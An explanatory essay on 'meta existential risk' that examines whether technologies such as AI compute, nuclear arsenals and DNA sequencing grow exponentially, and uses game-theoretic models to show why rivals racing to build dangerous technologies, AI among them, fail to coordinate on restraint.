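# Existential Risk from Interacting Exponential Technologies and Failures of Coordination

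## What is meta existential risk, and where did the idea come from?

Meta existential risk is the risk humanity creates for itself by developing fast-growing technologies that it cannot coordinate to stop or steer. An ordinary existential risk is a particular way humanity's future could end, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, while meta existential risk concerns what the man-made ones might have in common. The idea comes mostly from writers outside universities and has had little formal development, though parts of it are much older than the name.

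Suppose two rival countries learn that a new weapon is possible. Both governments think it might destroy them, and both would prefer that nobody build it. But neither can be sure that the other will hold back, and being the only one without the weapon looks worse than both having it. So both build it, and each speeds up when it learns that the other has started. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. Now suppose that the weapon doubles in power every few years, and that another technology that creates the same incentives appears every decade or so. People who worry about meta existential risk think humanity is in roughly this position, and that dealing with any single weapon doesn't change it.

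### Existential and global catastrophic risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* quotes his definition, in which the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 version, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), is similar but refers to premature extinction and to the potential for *desirable* development. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports that Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Ord adds that the word "humanity" does not mean that only humans count.

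For most purposes, the definitions are equivalent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. For example, a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of loss of life and well-being on a global scale. Writers often set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. Global catastrophic risks overlap with existential risks, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* warns against treating one category as a subset of another. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. The bloodless dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one, at least if deaths are the measure.

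The people who coined "meta existential risk" defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom or Ord, as an event that wipes out all sentient life on Earth. This definition fits poorly with their own examples, because an engineered virus that killed every human but left other sentient animals alive would not count. Yet Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that human extinction would plausibly be a massive catastrophe from an impartial point of view even if other species survived, because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and unusual intelligence. The broader sense makes the claim about technology worth discussing, since very few technologies threaten all sentient life.

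*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's methods, also objects to the broader sense, on the grounds that abstract definitions can hide moral assumptions. It proposes studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of whether humanity ought to continue. This separation is fairly easy to make for meta existential risk. Whether competition and powerful technology tend to produce disasters is a causal question, and people who disagree about the value of the far future can still investigate it together.

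### The definition and its parts

The full definition of meta existential risk has three conditions. First, a present or future technology grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period of time. Second, its growth conflicts with human values or with the Earth's physical and living systems. Third, people are unable to stop it, because many of them would have to hold back together.

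If any one of these conditions is missing, much of the danger disappears. A technology that grows fast and does what people want is progress. One that grows fast and does harm is a nuisance as long as governments can agree to restrain it. A harmful practice that nobody can restrain, but that stays the same size, may ruin a fishery without threatening humanity. The claim therefore depends on all of the conditions, and someone could reject it by rejecting any one of them. The phrase "unable to stop" also makes the claim absolute. It leaves no room for partial success, such as a treaty that slows an arms race by twenty years, which could matter a great deal.

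The words "present or future" make the claim "meta" because they extend it beyond a list of technologies that exist today. Its proponents expect more such technologies, each quicker and more powerful than the last, and conclude that solving the current problems one by one will not be enough. This is a forecast, and existing technologies provide only limited evidence for it.

The four entries on that list are artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. The curves offered as evidence measure different things. The AI curve shows the density of transistors on a chip, the nuclear weapons curve shows the number of warheads, and the climate change curve shows yearly carbon dioxide emissions. The warhead curve fits poorly with the others because it peaked late in the Cold War and then fell.

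Proponents sort the four risks into two kinds. AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons are problems of power, because the technology is dangerous in letting someone do a great deal, good or bad. Climate change is a problem of side effects, because the harm comes from carbon dioxide that factory owners emitted while pursuing other goals and had no reason to count as a cost. Proponents attribute each kind to a different coordination failure. Arms races drive the problems of power, since whoever stops to think about safety falls behind. The problem of side effects is driven by overuse of a commons, a resource open to all, since a country that cuts its emissions alone bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit.

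The proponents doubt that this pairing always holds, and concede that they have not formally worked out why it should. Their doubt seems right. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which is a biological danger with the structure of a commons, and an accidental laboratory leak can happen without a race. The pairing does not follow from the definition, but it is a useful first guess about what sort of agreement might help with a given technology.

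The term "meta existential risk" is not widely used. *Brendon Wong*, a Foresight Institute profile of the entrepreneur, applies it to part of the work of Roote, a nonprofit Wong co-founded, and defines it as the causes of existential threats. In *#77*, a newsletter issue about Roote, Lindmark admitted that the group had "mostly been cheering and critiquing from the sidelines". Related ideas are better known by other names. One is "metacrisis", the view that today's global crises share underlying causes. Another is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

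### Schmachtenberger's generator functions

The idea comes most directly from Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker and co-founder of the company Neurohacker Collective. He holds that man-made catastrophic risks are symptoms of a few "generator functions", or underlying processes that produce many separate risks. He had presented the idea in public by the start of 2019, when Prljic (2019), in *Solving a generation functions of existential risk*, recommended a three-part podcast on it to an online discussion group. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* states the idea most concisely and names two generator functions.

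One concerns rivalry: "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." Schmachtenberger explained the reasoning in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, starting with animals. Lions and gazelles are rivals, but they mutate at similar rates, so when lions get a little faster, gazelles do too. Nor is any lion much stronger than the average lion. If a lion suddenly became a thousand times faster, it would eat all the gazelles and then starve. Humans escape this balance because they can work out an abstract principle, such as sharpness, and use it to build a better tool long before their prey or surroundings can adapt.

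When one human group deploys a new tool, its rivals see it, copy it and improve on it, so no advantage lasts and the general level of power keeps rising. A group that refuses to compete loses by default. Schmachtenberger illustrated this on the Future Thinkers podcast with the example of peaceful tribes wiped out by militarised neighbours. In a later conversation on the podcast, he said that rivalry harms the opponent directly and also indirectly harms the commons both sides depend on. If power grows exponentially and some of it always causes harm, the harm will eventually exceed what a finite planet can withstand.

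If one accepts the premises, even a large increase in the harm the world can absorb adds relatively little time. If harm starts at *h* and grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, it reaches *K*, the most the world can absorb, after ln(*K*/*h*)/*g* years. With harm doubling every ten years, a world able to absorb a thousand times the present amount lasts about a century. Increasing that limit another thousandfold adds about one more century.

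But this argument depends heavily on the premise that harm keeps pace with power, and a greater capacity for harm doesn't always lead to more harm. States went from a handful of nuclear weapons in 1945 to tens of thousands, and none has used one in war since August of that year. If people use a shrinking share of their destructive power, total harm need not grow. Schmachtenberger could fairly reply that a single failure with nuclear weapons is enough, but that argument depends on the chance of a rare event, not on harm accumulating exponentially.

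Jim Rutt, the host, raised a different objection, that ending rivalry may be unnecessary. He suggested that a democracy could instead get money out of politics and make polluters pay the full cost of what they do, and said that Elinor Ostrom's theories of how people manage commons assume a surrounding competitive economy. Schmachtenberger answered that this is formally impossible because a strong economic interest ends up corrupting any law meant to restrain it. This happens often, but a generalisation from political experience falls well short of an impossibility proof. A single law that lastingly restrained a strong interest would count against the general claim, which Schmachtenberger needs to conclude that civilisation must drop win-lose competition altogether.

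The other generator function concerns what industrial society does to its surroundings. Schmachtenberger distinguishes complicated systems, such as power grids, which people design and which cannot repair themselves, from complex systems, such as forests, which organise and repair themselves. He argues that complicated systems steadily absorb the complex ones they depend on. They run as open loops, depleting resources at one end and accumulating waste at the other. His example on Future Thinkers was a tree, which feeds pollinators, holds topsoil in place, takes in carbon dioxide and does countless other things while it stands, but serves only one purpose once it is cut into boards worth $10,000. He told The Jim Rutt Show that greater efficiency does not solve the problem, because people who save a fifth of their energy find new profitable uses for it and may end up consuming more.

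This depletion argument depends less on the rivalry argument than the usual presentation suggests. A single world government with no rivals could still exhaust its soil. Depletion does not require exponential growth either, because taking slightly more each year than a system replaces will eventually empty it, even at a steady rate. The formula of fast-growing technology plus failed coordination therefore describes the rivalry argument quite well but the depletion argument only in part.

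It is also unclear why there should be two generator functions. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, an overview of risks on the same website, gives a longer list of examples that includes perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decisions about matters with long-term consequences. It attributes "[almost] all" catastrophic risks to shared causes, whereas the compact statement says this of all man-made risks. In an interview, Schmachtenberger treated the loss of shared understanding as central, because competitors gain by hoarding information and spreading falsehoods. The compact statement also traces both functions to a deeper cause, which is that science has given people a solid theory of causation while nobody has an equally well-grounded theory of choice. These accounts may be compatible, but since they list different root causes, it is probably better to read "generator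 function" as a way of grouping risks than as the result of an analysis that others could repeat and check.

If the scenarios share the same causes, averting one leaves little time before the next, so most of the effort should go to addressing those causes.

### Von Neumann and Joy

Much of this was in print by the middle of the twentieth century. In *Can we survive technology?*, published in *Fortune* magazine, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that technological progress was taking place in an environment that had become "both undersized and underorganized". His argument does not depend on exponential curves. Machines had been getting faster since the eighteenth century, but human reaction times and habits had not. People therefore used the extra speed mainly to operate over larger areas rather than to finish sooner.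 For a century and a half, expanding into new territory and forming larger political units absorbed the strain. By the 1950s the relevant area was the whole Earth, and there was no more room. He wrote that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

Von Neumann considered nuclear energy, automation, communications and climate control together, and attributed the danger to what they had in common. All were useful, potentially destructive and global in their effects. He wrote, "It is not a particular perverse destructiveness of one particular invention that creates danger." His treatment of climate also does not fit the later division between power and side effects. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, but he worried more that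 states would learn to change the climate on purpose and use it as a weapon.

He then explained why banning the worst technologies would fail. The sciences are so intertwined that in the long run only a halt to all technological progress would work. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that even military secrecy separates them for only perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last much longer. Whoever broke a ban would gain an advantage, so it would have to be enforced worldwide. An authority strong enough to do that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He thought the most important obstacle was that prohibition went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after the disasters had happened.

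Von Neumann has a mixed record as a forecaster. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would deliberately alter the climate on a similar schedule, but neither happened. His reasoning about bans does not depend on those predictions, and it is still the most careful early explanation of why a dangerous technology is hard to stop. It is also less hopeful than the reasoning of Schmachtenberger, who wants solutions that remove whole categories of risk. Von Neumann wrote that "for progress there is no cure", and expected whatever safety was possible to come from a long series of small, correct decisions.

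Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took the next step in a *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials, closely guarded information and, in practice, a state. The newer technologies would need only knowledge, he wrote, which would put mass destruction "within the reach of individuals or small groups". Engineered microbes and self-replicating machines could also multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. And companies were developing these technologies for profit, so they were not confined to government laboratories.

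This makes coordination harder than in the example of two rivals. Two states can watch and threaten each other, but a million laboratories cannot, and one reckless group among them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even a perfect agreement between the great powers would therefore leave Joy's danger in place. Joy also thought a new arms race over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk of all. His precedent was the atomic bomb, which scientists kept working on after Germany's defeat removed the original reason for building it. A plan for international control reached the United Nations in 1946 but was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

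Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was likely within twenty years, but they have not appeared. His guess that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 has held up far better. His argument about small groups now rests mainly on biology and computing, and only a little on nanotechnology.

Joy and von Neumann disagree outright on the remedy. Joy rejected defensive shields as either unachievable or as dangerous as the things they would guard against. He called instead for "relinquishment", a deliberate decision not to develop some technologies or seek some knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons, partly because they are hard to invent but easy for others to copy, and that the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. But he accepted that the new technologies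 could not be neatly divided into military and commercial uses, whereas nuclear technology mostly could. He wrote that enforcement would require something like the verification regime for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale. That regime is a weak model, since the convention provides for no routine inspections.

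## Are the technologies growing exponentially, and does the danger depend on it?

Meta existential risk, as its proponents define it, requires a technology that grows exponentially. A quantity that starts at *x* and doubles every *T* years reaches *x* · 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. No physical quantity can grow this way forever, because money, materials or buyers eventually run short. Many technologies instead follow something like an S-curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, and then levels off near a ceiling.

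Well before its midpoint, an S-curve is almost exactly an exponential. The standard S-curve, the logistic, has the formula *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))), where *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the date at which the curve is halfway there, and *r* is the early growth rate. At 1% of its ceiling, the curve is 1% below the exponential it started on, and at 10% it is 10% below. Few measures of technology are accurate to within 10%, so a technology could get a tenth of the way to its ceiling before anyone could tell from the data that it had one. If the technology has been doubling every year, someone who extends that trend from the 10% mark will expect it to reach the ceiling in 3.3 years, but on that date it will be only just over halfway.

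Past exponential growth is therefore weak evidence of how long the growth will last. But even if growth levels off, an S-curve is about as dangerous as an exponential if its ceiling lies far above the level at which the technology could end civilisation.

### Warheads and DNA

The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and about 20,000 in 1960, doubling every 20 months. Had that rate continued, there would have been over a billion by 1986. Instead, the number peaked that year at about 70,000, then fell because of arms control and the end of the Cold War. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that about 12,200 remained in early 2025.

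The danger was not proportional to the number of nuclear warheads. The arsenals of 1960 could already destroy the main cities of both superpowers, so the next 50,000 warheads added much less danger than the first few thousand. Cutting the arsenals by more than 80% did not remove the possibility of a catastrophe.

An early critic of the exponential argument suggested that explosive power, or its cost per ton, was a more relevant measure than the number of warheads. Explosive power followed a different curve from warhead numbers. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons of TNT. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 million tons, over 3,000 times as much, and nobody has tested a larger one since. The total yield of the American arsenal peaked around 1960, several years before its warhead count, as the military moved to smaller weapons.

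Cost per ton is more relevant to Joy's worry about who can obtain the means of mass destruction, but it misses the main obstacle, which is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Eighty years after the first bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons. If the price of a first bomb had halved every two years, many more states would probably have them.

DNA sequencing, or reading the letters of a genome, is the usual example of exponential progress in biology. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of one human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, $29,000 in late 2010, $1,200 in late 2015 and $525 in May 2022. The pace of the fall varied. The cost halved about every 19 months until 2007, then every four or five months until late 2010 as new machines arrived, but only about every five years after 2015. The fall may have sped up again since 2022.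 In 2024 Ultima Genomics was selling a machine that it said could read a genome for $100, although a manufacturer's figure may leave out costs that the institute counted.

Reading DNA is also less worrying than writing it. Prices for synthetic genes fell from several dollars a letter in the early 2000s to roughly ten cents by the late 2010s, a much slower decline than in the price of reading DNA. At that price, the DNA for many viruses costs less than a used car. Halving the price again would make little difference to someone who lacks the skill to turn DNA into a working virus. Once cost is no longer the main obstacle, we can't infer much about the danger from how fast it falls.

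### The computing power behind AI

The original case for treating AI as an exponential technology relied on transistor density, which doubled roughly every two years for decades. Another critic objected that density does not measure useful computation. Heat prevents a chip from running all its transistors at full power at once, programmers struggle to write code that uses much of the circuitry at the same time, and software tends to get slower as hardware gets faster. The critic warned that people may misinterpret even counts of arithmetic operations per second.

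These objections apply more to desktop computers than to modern AI. Training a language model consists largely of multiplications that thousands of chips can do in parallel, so a developer who wants more computation can buy more chips. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, as updated on 5 November, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Transistor density never grew nearly that fast, so the transistor curve was a poor measure of AI mainly because it understated the growth.

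Most of the increase comes from spending. AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, while Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

There are already reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. Part of that growth has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Chip supply is another constraint. Even if runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, the computing power used for training must grow about 3.6-fold a year for training compute to grow fivefold. But the computing power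 of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

The leading developers have so far outpaced supply by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, and that their growth would then depend more directly on total production. Companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes. A slowdown within a few years therefore seems likely, though even 2.5-fold growth would be very fast for almost any other industry.

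### Why a straight line cannot settle the shape of progress

People fear what AI can do, and compute is only an input to that. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year.

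For mid-November 2026, the trend gave a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. A model that scored 174 then would be about five months ahead of the trend. But because 174 is at the top of that interval, it would be only weak evidence that progress had sped up again.

The index has followed a straight line since 2024, but this doesn't show that AI ability is growing steadily rather than exponentially. To build the index, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(*C* − *D*)). Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any difference into a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch AI then finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the results.

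Gregory Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the distances between models on such a scale depend on the curve chosen to fit the data. With a logistic curve and an α of 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below, so the models are three units apart. Other curves can fit the data just as well but give different distances. The zero point is arbitrary too. Epoch AI used to give GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, because it changed the scale. Exponential growth means multiplying by a constant factor, and multiplication has no clear meaning on a scale without a true zero.

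The same benchmark scores are consistent with either exponential or steady growth in real ability, depending on how much ability each point on the index represents. If ability doubles with every 14 points, the straight line represents exponential growth, with a doubling every year. If every point instead represents the same amount of extra ability, the line represents steady growth.

A different measure produces a curve that looks exponential. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Lewis argues that this graph and Epoch AI's are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, since the logarithm of task length tracks Epoch AI's index fairly well. He suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, steady improvement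 in AI would produce exponential growth in task length. It would also be odd to treat task length as ability, because it rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, and that one update would then count as more progress than everything before it.

Even the acceleration in 2024 is uncertain. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The newer benchmarks also concentrate on the kinds of reasoning that newer models are good at. These differences could make steady progress look like acceleration, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

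Lewis argues persuasively against reading the shape of progress from these graphs. Still, a model that does much better than another across many tests is probably more capable, whatever the size of the gap in capability. Danger also depends on particular abilities, such as being able to break into a well-defended computer network without help. The date a model acquires such an ability doesn't depend on how anyone draws the graph's axis. For assessing meta existential risk, the time between such dates is more useful than the curvature of a line.

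### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A more direct way to check whether AI progress is exponential is to look for a process that would make it so. A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its present size, as with bacteria that have plenty of food. AI could grow this way if better AI made AI research proportionally faster.

The evidence from Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

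The two statements can be reconciled. According to The News International's summary of the October findings, AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If writing code takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI reduces that time to zero, the whole project goes only 1.25 times as fast. AI could also contribute a great deal without speeding up progress if the remaining problems are getting harder. And Kavukcuoglu was talking partly about the release schedule. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without learning to build them faster. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

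The October finding is stronger evidence about the speed of research because it addresses that question directly, but it covers one company at one time. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR found nothing in algorithms, data or compute that would clearly hold progress back during the coming year, and thought there was a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. As Globaia notes in a summary, this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It would be unwise to assume that the feedback is already strong or that it will stay weak.

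### What a delay costs

Growth matters for safety partly because institutions take time to respond. Suppose a government notices a dangerous capability and needs five years to pass a law, set up an agency and hire people who understand the subject. If the capability doubles every year, the new agency faces 2^5 = 32 times the capability that the government first noticed. If it doubles every two years, the agency faces 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times. In general, a capability that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) during a delay of *L* years, so halving the delay has the same effect as doubling *T*.

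Applying the same five-year delay to measured growth rates gives very different results:

| Quantity | Period of the trend | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training leading AI models | 2020–2026 | 5× | about 3,100× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2024–2026 | 2.5× | about 100× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2026 | 1.49× | about 7× |
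| Nuclear warheads | 1950–1960 | 1.5× | about 8× |
| DNA read per dollar | 2015–2022 | 1.14× | about 2× |

Someone could cite the top row to alarm a legislature or the bottom row to reassure it, but none of these figures measures danger. A model trained with 3,100 times as much compute is not 3,100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, and training compute may not keep growing at that rate, for the reasons above.

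A late rule can still work. The European Union's AI Act, on which negotiators agreed in December 2023, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26, or fifty times that threshold. Because the threshold is a minimum, growth has brought more models under the rule. The risk is that regulators will have too many models to oversee properly, or that duties written for weaker models will be inadequate for stronger ones.

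### Where exponential growth is essential

Linear growth can be just as bad over a single five-year delay. If a capability increases each year by an amount equal to its starting level, it will be six times as large after five years, slightly more than the 5.7 times it would reach by doubling every two years. Over a second five-year delay, the linearly growing capability goes from six times its original level to eleven, an increase of only about 1.8-fold. The exponential one multiplies by 5.7 again, and will do so over every later delay for as long as the trend lasts. The claim that institutions with a fixed delay will never catch up therefore depends on exponential growth, or something close to it.

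Schmachtenberger's argument that making the world able to absorb more harm adds little time depends on harm growing exponentially. If harm instead rises by the same amount each year, doubling what the world can absorb roughly doubles the time available, and building a more resilient society becomes a much better plan.

Most of the rest of the argument for existential risk does not require exponential growth. Two rivals can race to build a weapon whether its power doubles every year or grows by a tenth. Climate change doesn't depend on exponential growth either. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly 1% more than the year before. At that rate, they would take about 70 years to double. But warming depends mainly on the total emitted over time, so the world would keep getting hotter even if yearly emissions stopped growing. And some capabilities,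 such as a method for making a highly lethal and contagious virus, would be dangerous as soon as they existed, however slowly they were developed.

For these cases, it is enough that a technology's capacity for harm grows faster than institutions adapt. This is a better condition than exponential growth because it does not exclude slow dangers or treat all fast growth as a threat. It is harder to test, however, because there is no standard measure of how fast governments adapt. It also makes the parts of the definition less separate, since how fast is too fast depends on how well people coordinate. If a dangerous capability doubled every year, governments that could agree on a response within six months would face only about 1.4 times the original capability, but almost any growth would be too fast for governments that never agreed.

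## Why do people who see a shared danger fail to stop it?

Governments and companies can fail to agree on restraint even when they all understand the danger and want to avoid it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several explanations. The right remedy for a given technology depends on which explanation fits it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

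Suppose two companies are developing the same powerful technology, and each can either be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 1. A company that is careful while its rival rushes gets 0. The remaining payoff, for a company that rushes while its rival is careful, determines which of two famous games they are playing.

| One company's choice | Its payoff if the rival is careful | Its payoff if the rival rushes |
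|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, in a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that rushes alone captures the market and gets 4 points. Rushing earns a company one point more than being careful, whatever its rival does, so both companies rush and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because even a company certain that its rival would be careful would gain by rushing. The companies need enforcement, such as a regulator that fines rushing by more than one point. Both would then be careful, and neither would have to pay the fine.

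In the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare, a company does best to be careful if its rival is careful and to rush if its rival rushes. Two careful companies get 3 each, and two rushing companies get 1 each. If only one company rushes, it gets only 2, because a disaster would hit it too, and the careful company gets 0. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* on average and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half. No fine is necessary, but two companies that doubt each other can still both rush. They need a reason to trust each other, such as inspections or a visible first step.

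A race that could kill everyone, including the winner, can be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how likely the racers think disaster is. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 if both are careful, while a company that rushes alone gets 4 if all goes well and 0 in a disaster. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects 3.6 from rushing alone, more than the 3 from mutual care, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. A company that puts the chance at 50% expects only 2, so it faces a stag hunt. Two rivals can therefore disagree about which game they are in, and reassurance about the other's care will work only on the one that sees a stag hunt.

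Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can give rivals a reason to cooperate. Suppose that if a company rushes once, its rival will rush in every later round. The company then gains one point now and loses two in each later round, so it should stay careful as long as the chance of another round is always above one third. Repetition helps less with existential risks, because a race to a decisive technology may have only one round that matters, and a catastrophe leaves nobody to retaliate.

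At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt. Amodei's preference for a mutual pause fits either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in each game both companies do better when both are careful, but his worry about enforcement sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma.

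*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that push a technology forward until they choose to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but adds to the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Early on, the proportional gain in profit from going further exceeds the added risk, so each firm keeps going whatever the other does. Once the added risk exceeds the gain, each firm wants to stop if the other stops. The same race can therefore begin as something like a prisoner's dilemma and become a stag hunt as the technology gets more dangerous.

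If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they never go past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If detection is slow, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium, meaning neither firm could do better by changing course alone. Trust also matters. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection can do harm in this case, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

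### When knowing more about rivals makes a race worse

Information looks less beneficial in an older model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

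A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know when they choose their safety levels. For *µ* = 2, the formulas give these results:

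| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams at full enmity, disaster occurs 42% of the time when they have complete knowledge and never when they have none. A team that knows nothing has little reason to cut corners, because lowering its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by only half a point. It would also run the extra risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which at least cancels the gain.

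When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were more careful, the runner-up could win by taking fewer precautions. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Closer races are therefore more dangerous, and adding teams tends to make races closer.

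In this model, full public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when both skill and enmity matter little. But neither is ever safer than complete ignorance, and at high enmity each step towards openness adds risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy from *Racing to Ruin*, by the same economists. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. At low levels of risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels either racing or pacing can be sustained, and at high levels only pacing can. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because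 a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to give up. In the 2026 model, firms watch each other continuously and can respond, so openness lets each firm hold back on condition that the other does too. Openness about capabilities should therefore help most while rivals can still adjust their speed in response to each other, and least in a final sprint. AI developers probably can't have the ignorance that makes teams safer in the 2013 model, since they can test each other's released models. Armstrong and his co-authors also concede that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need.

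Faster safety research does not remove the problem. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk rises in proportion to capability's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability. In their model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, so even the pace that is best for both firms may be too fast for everyone else.

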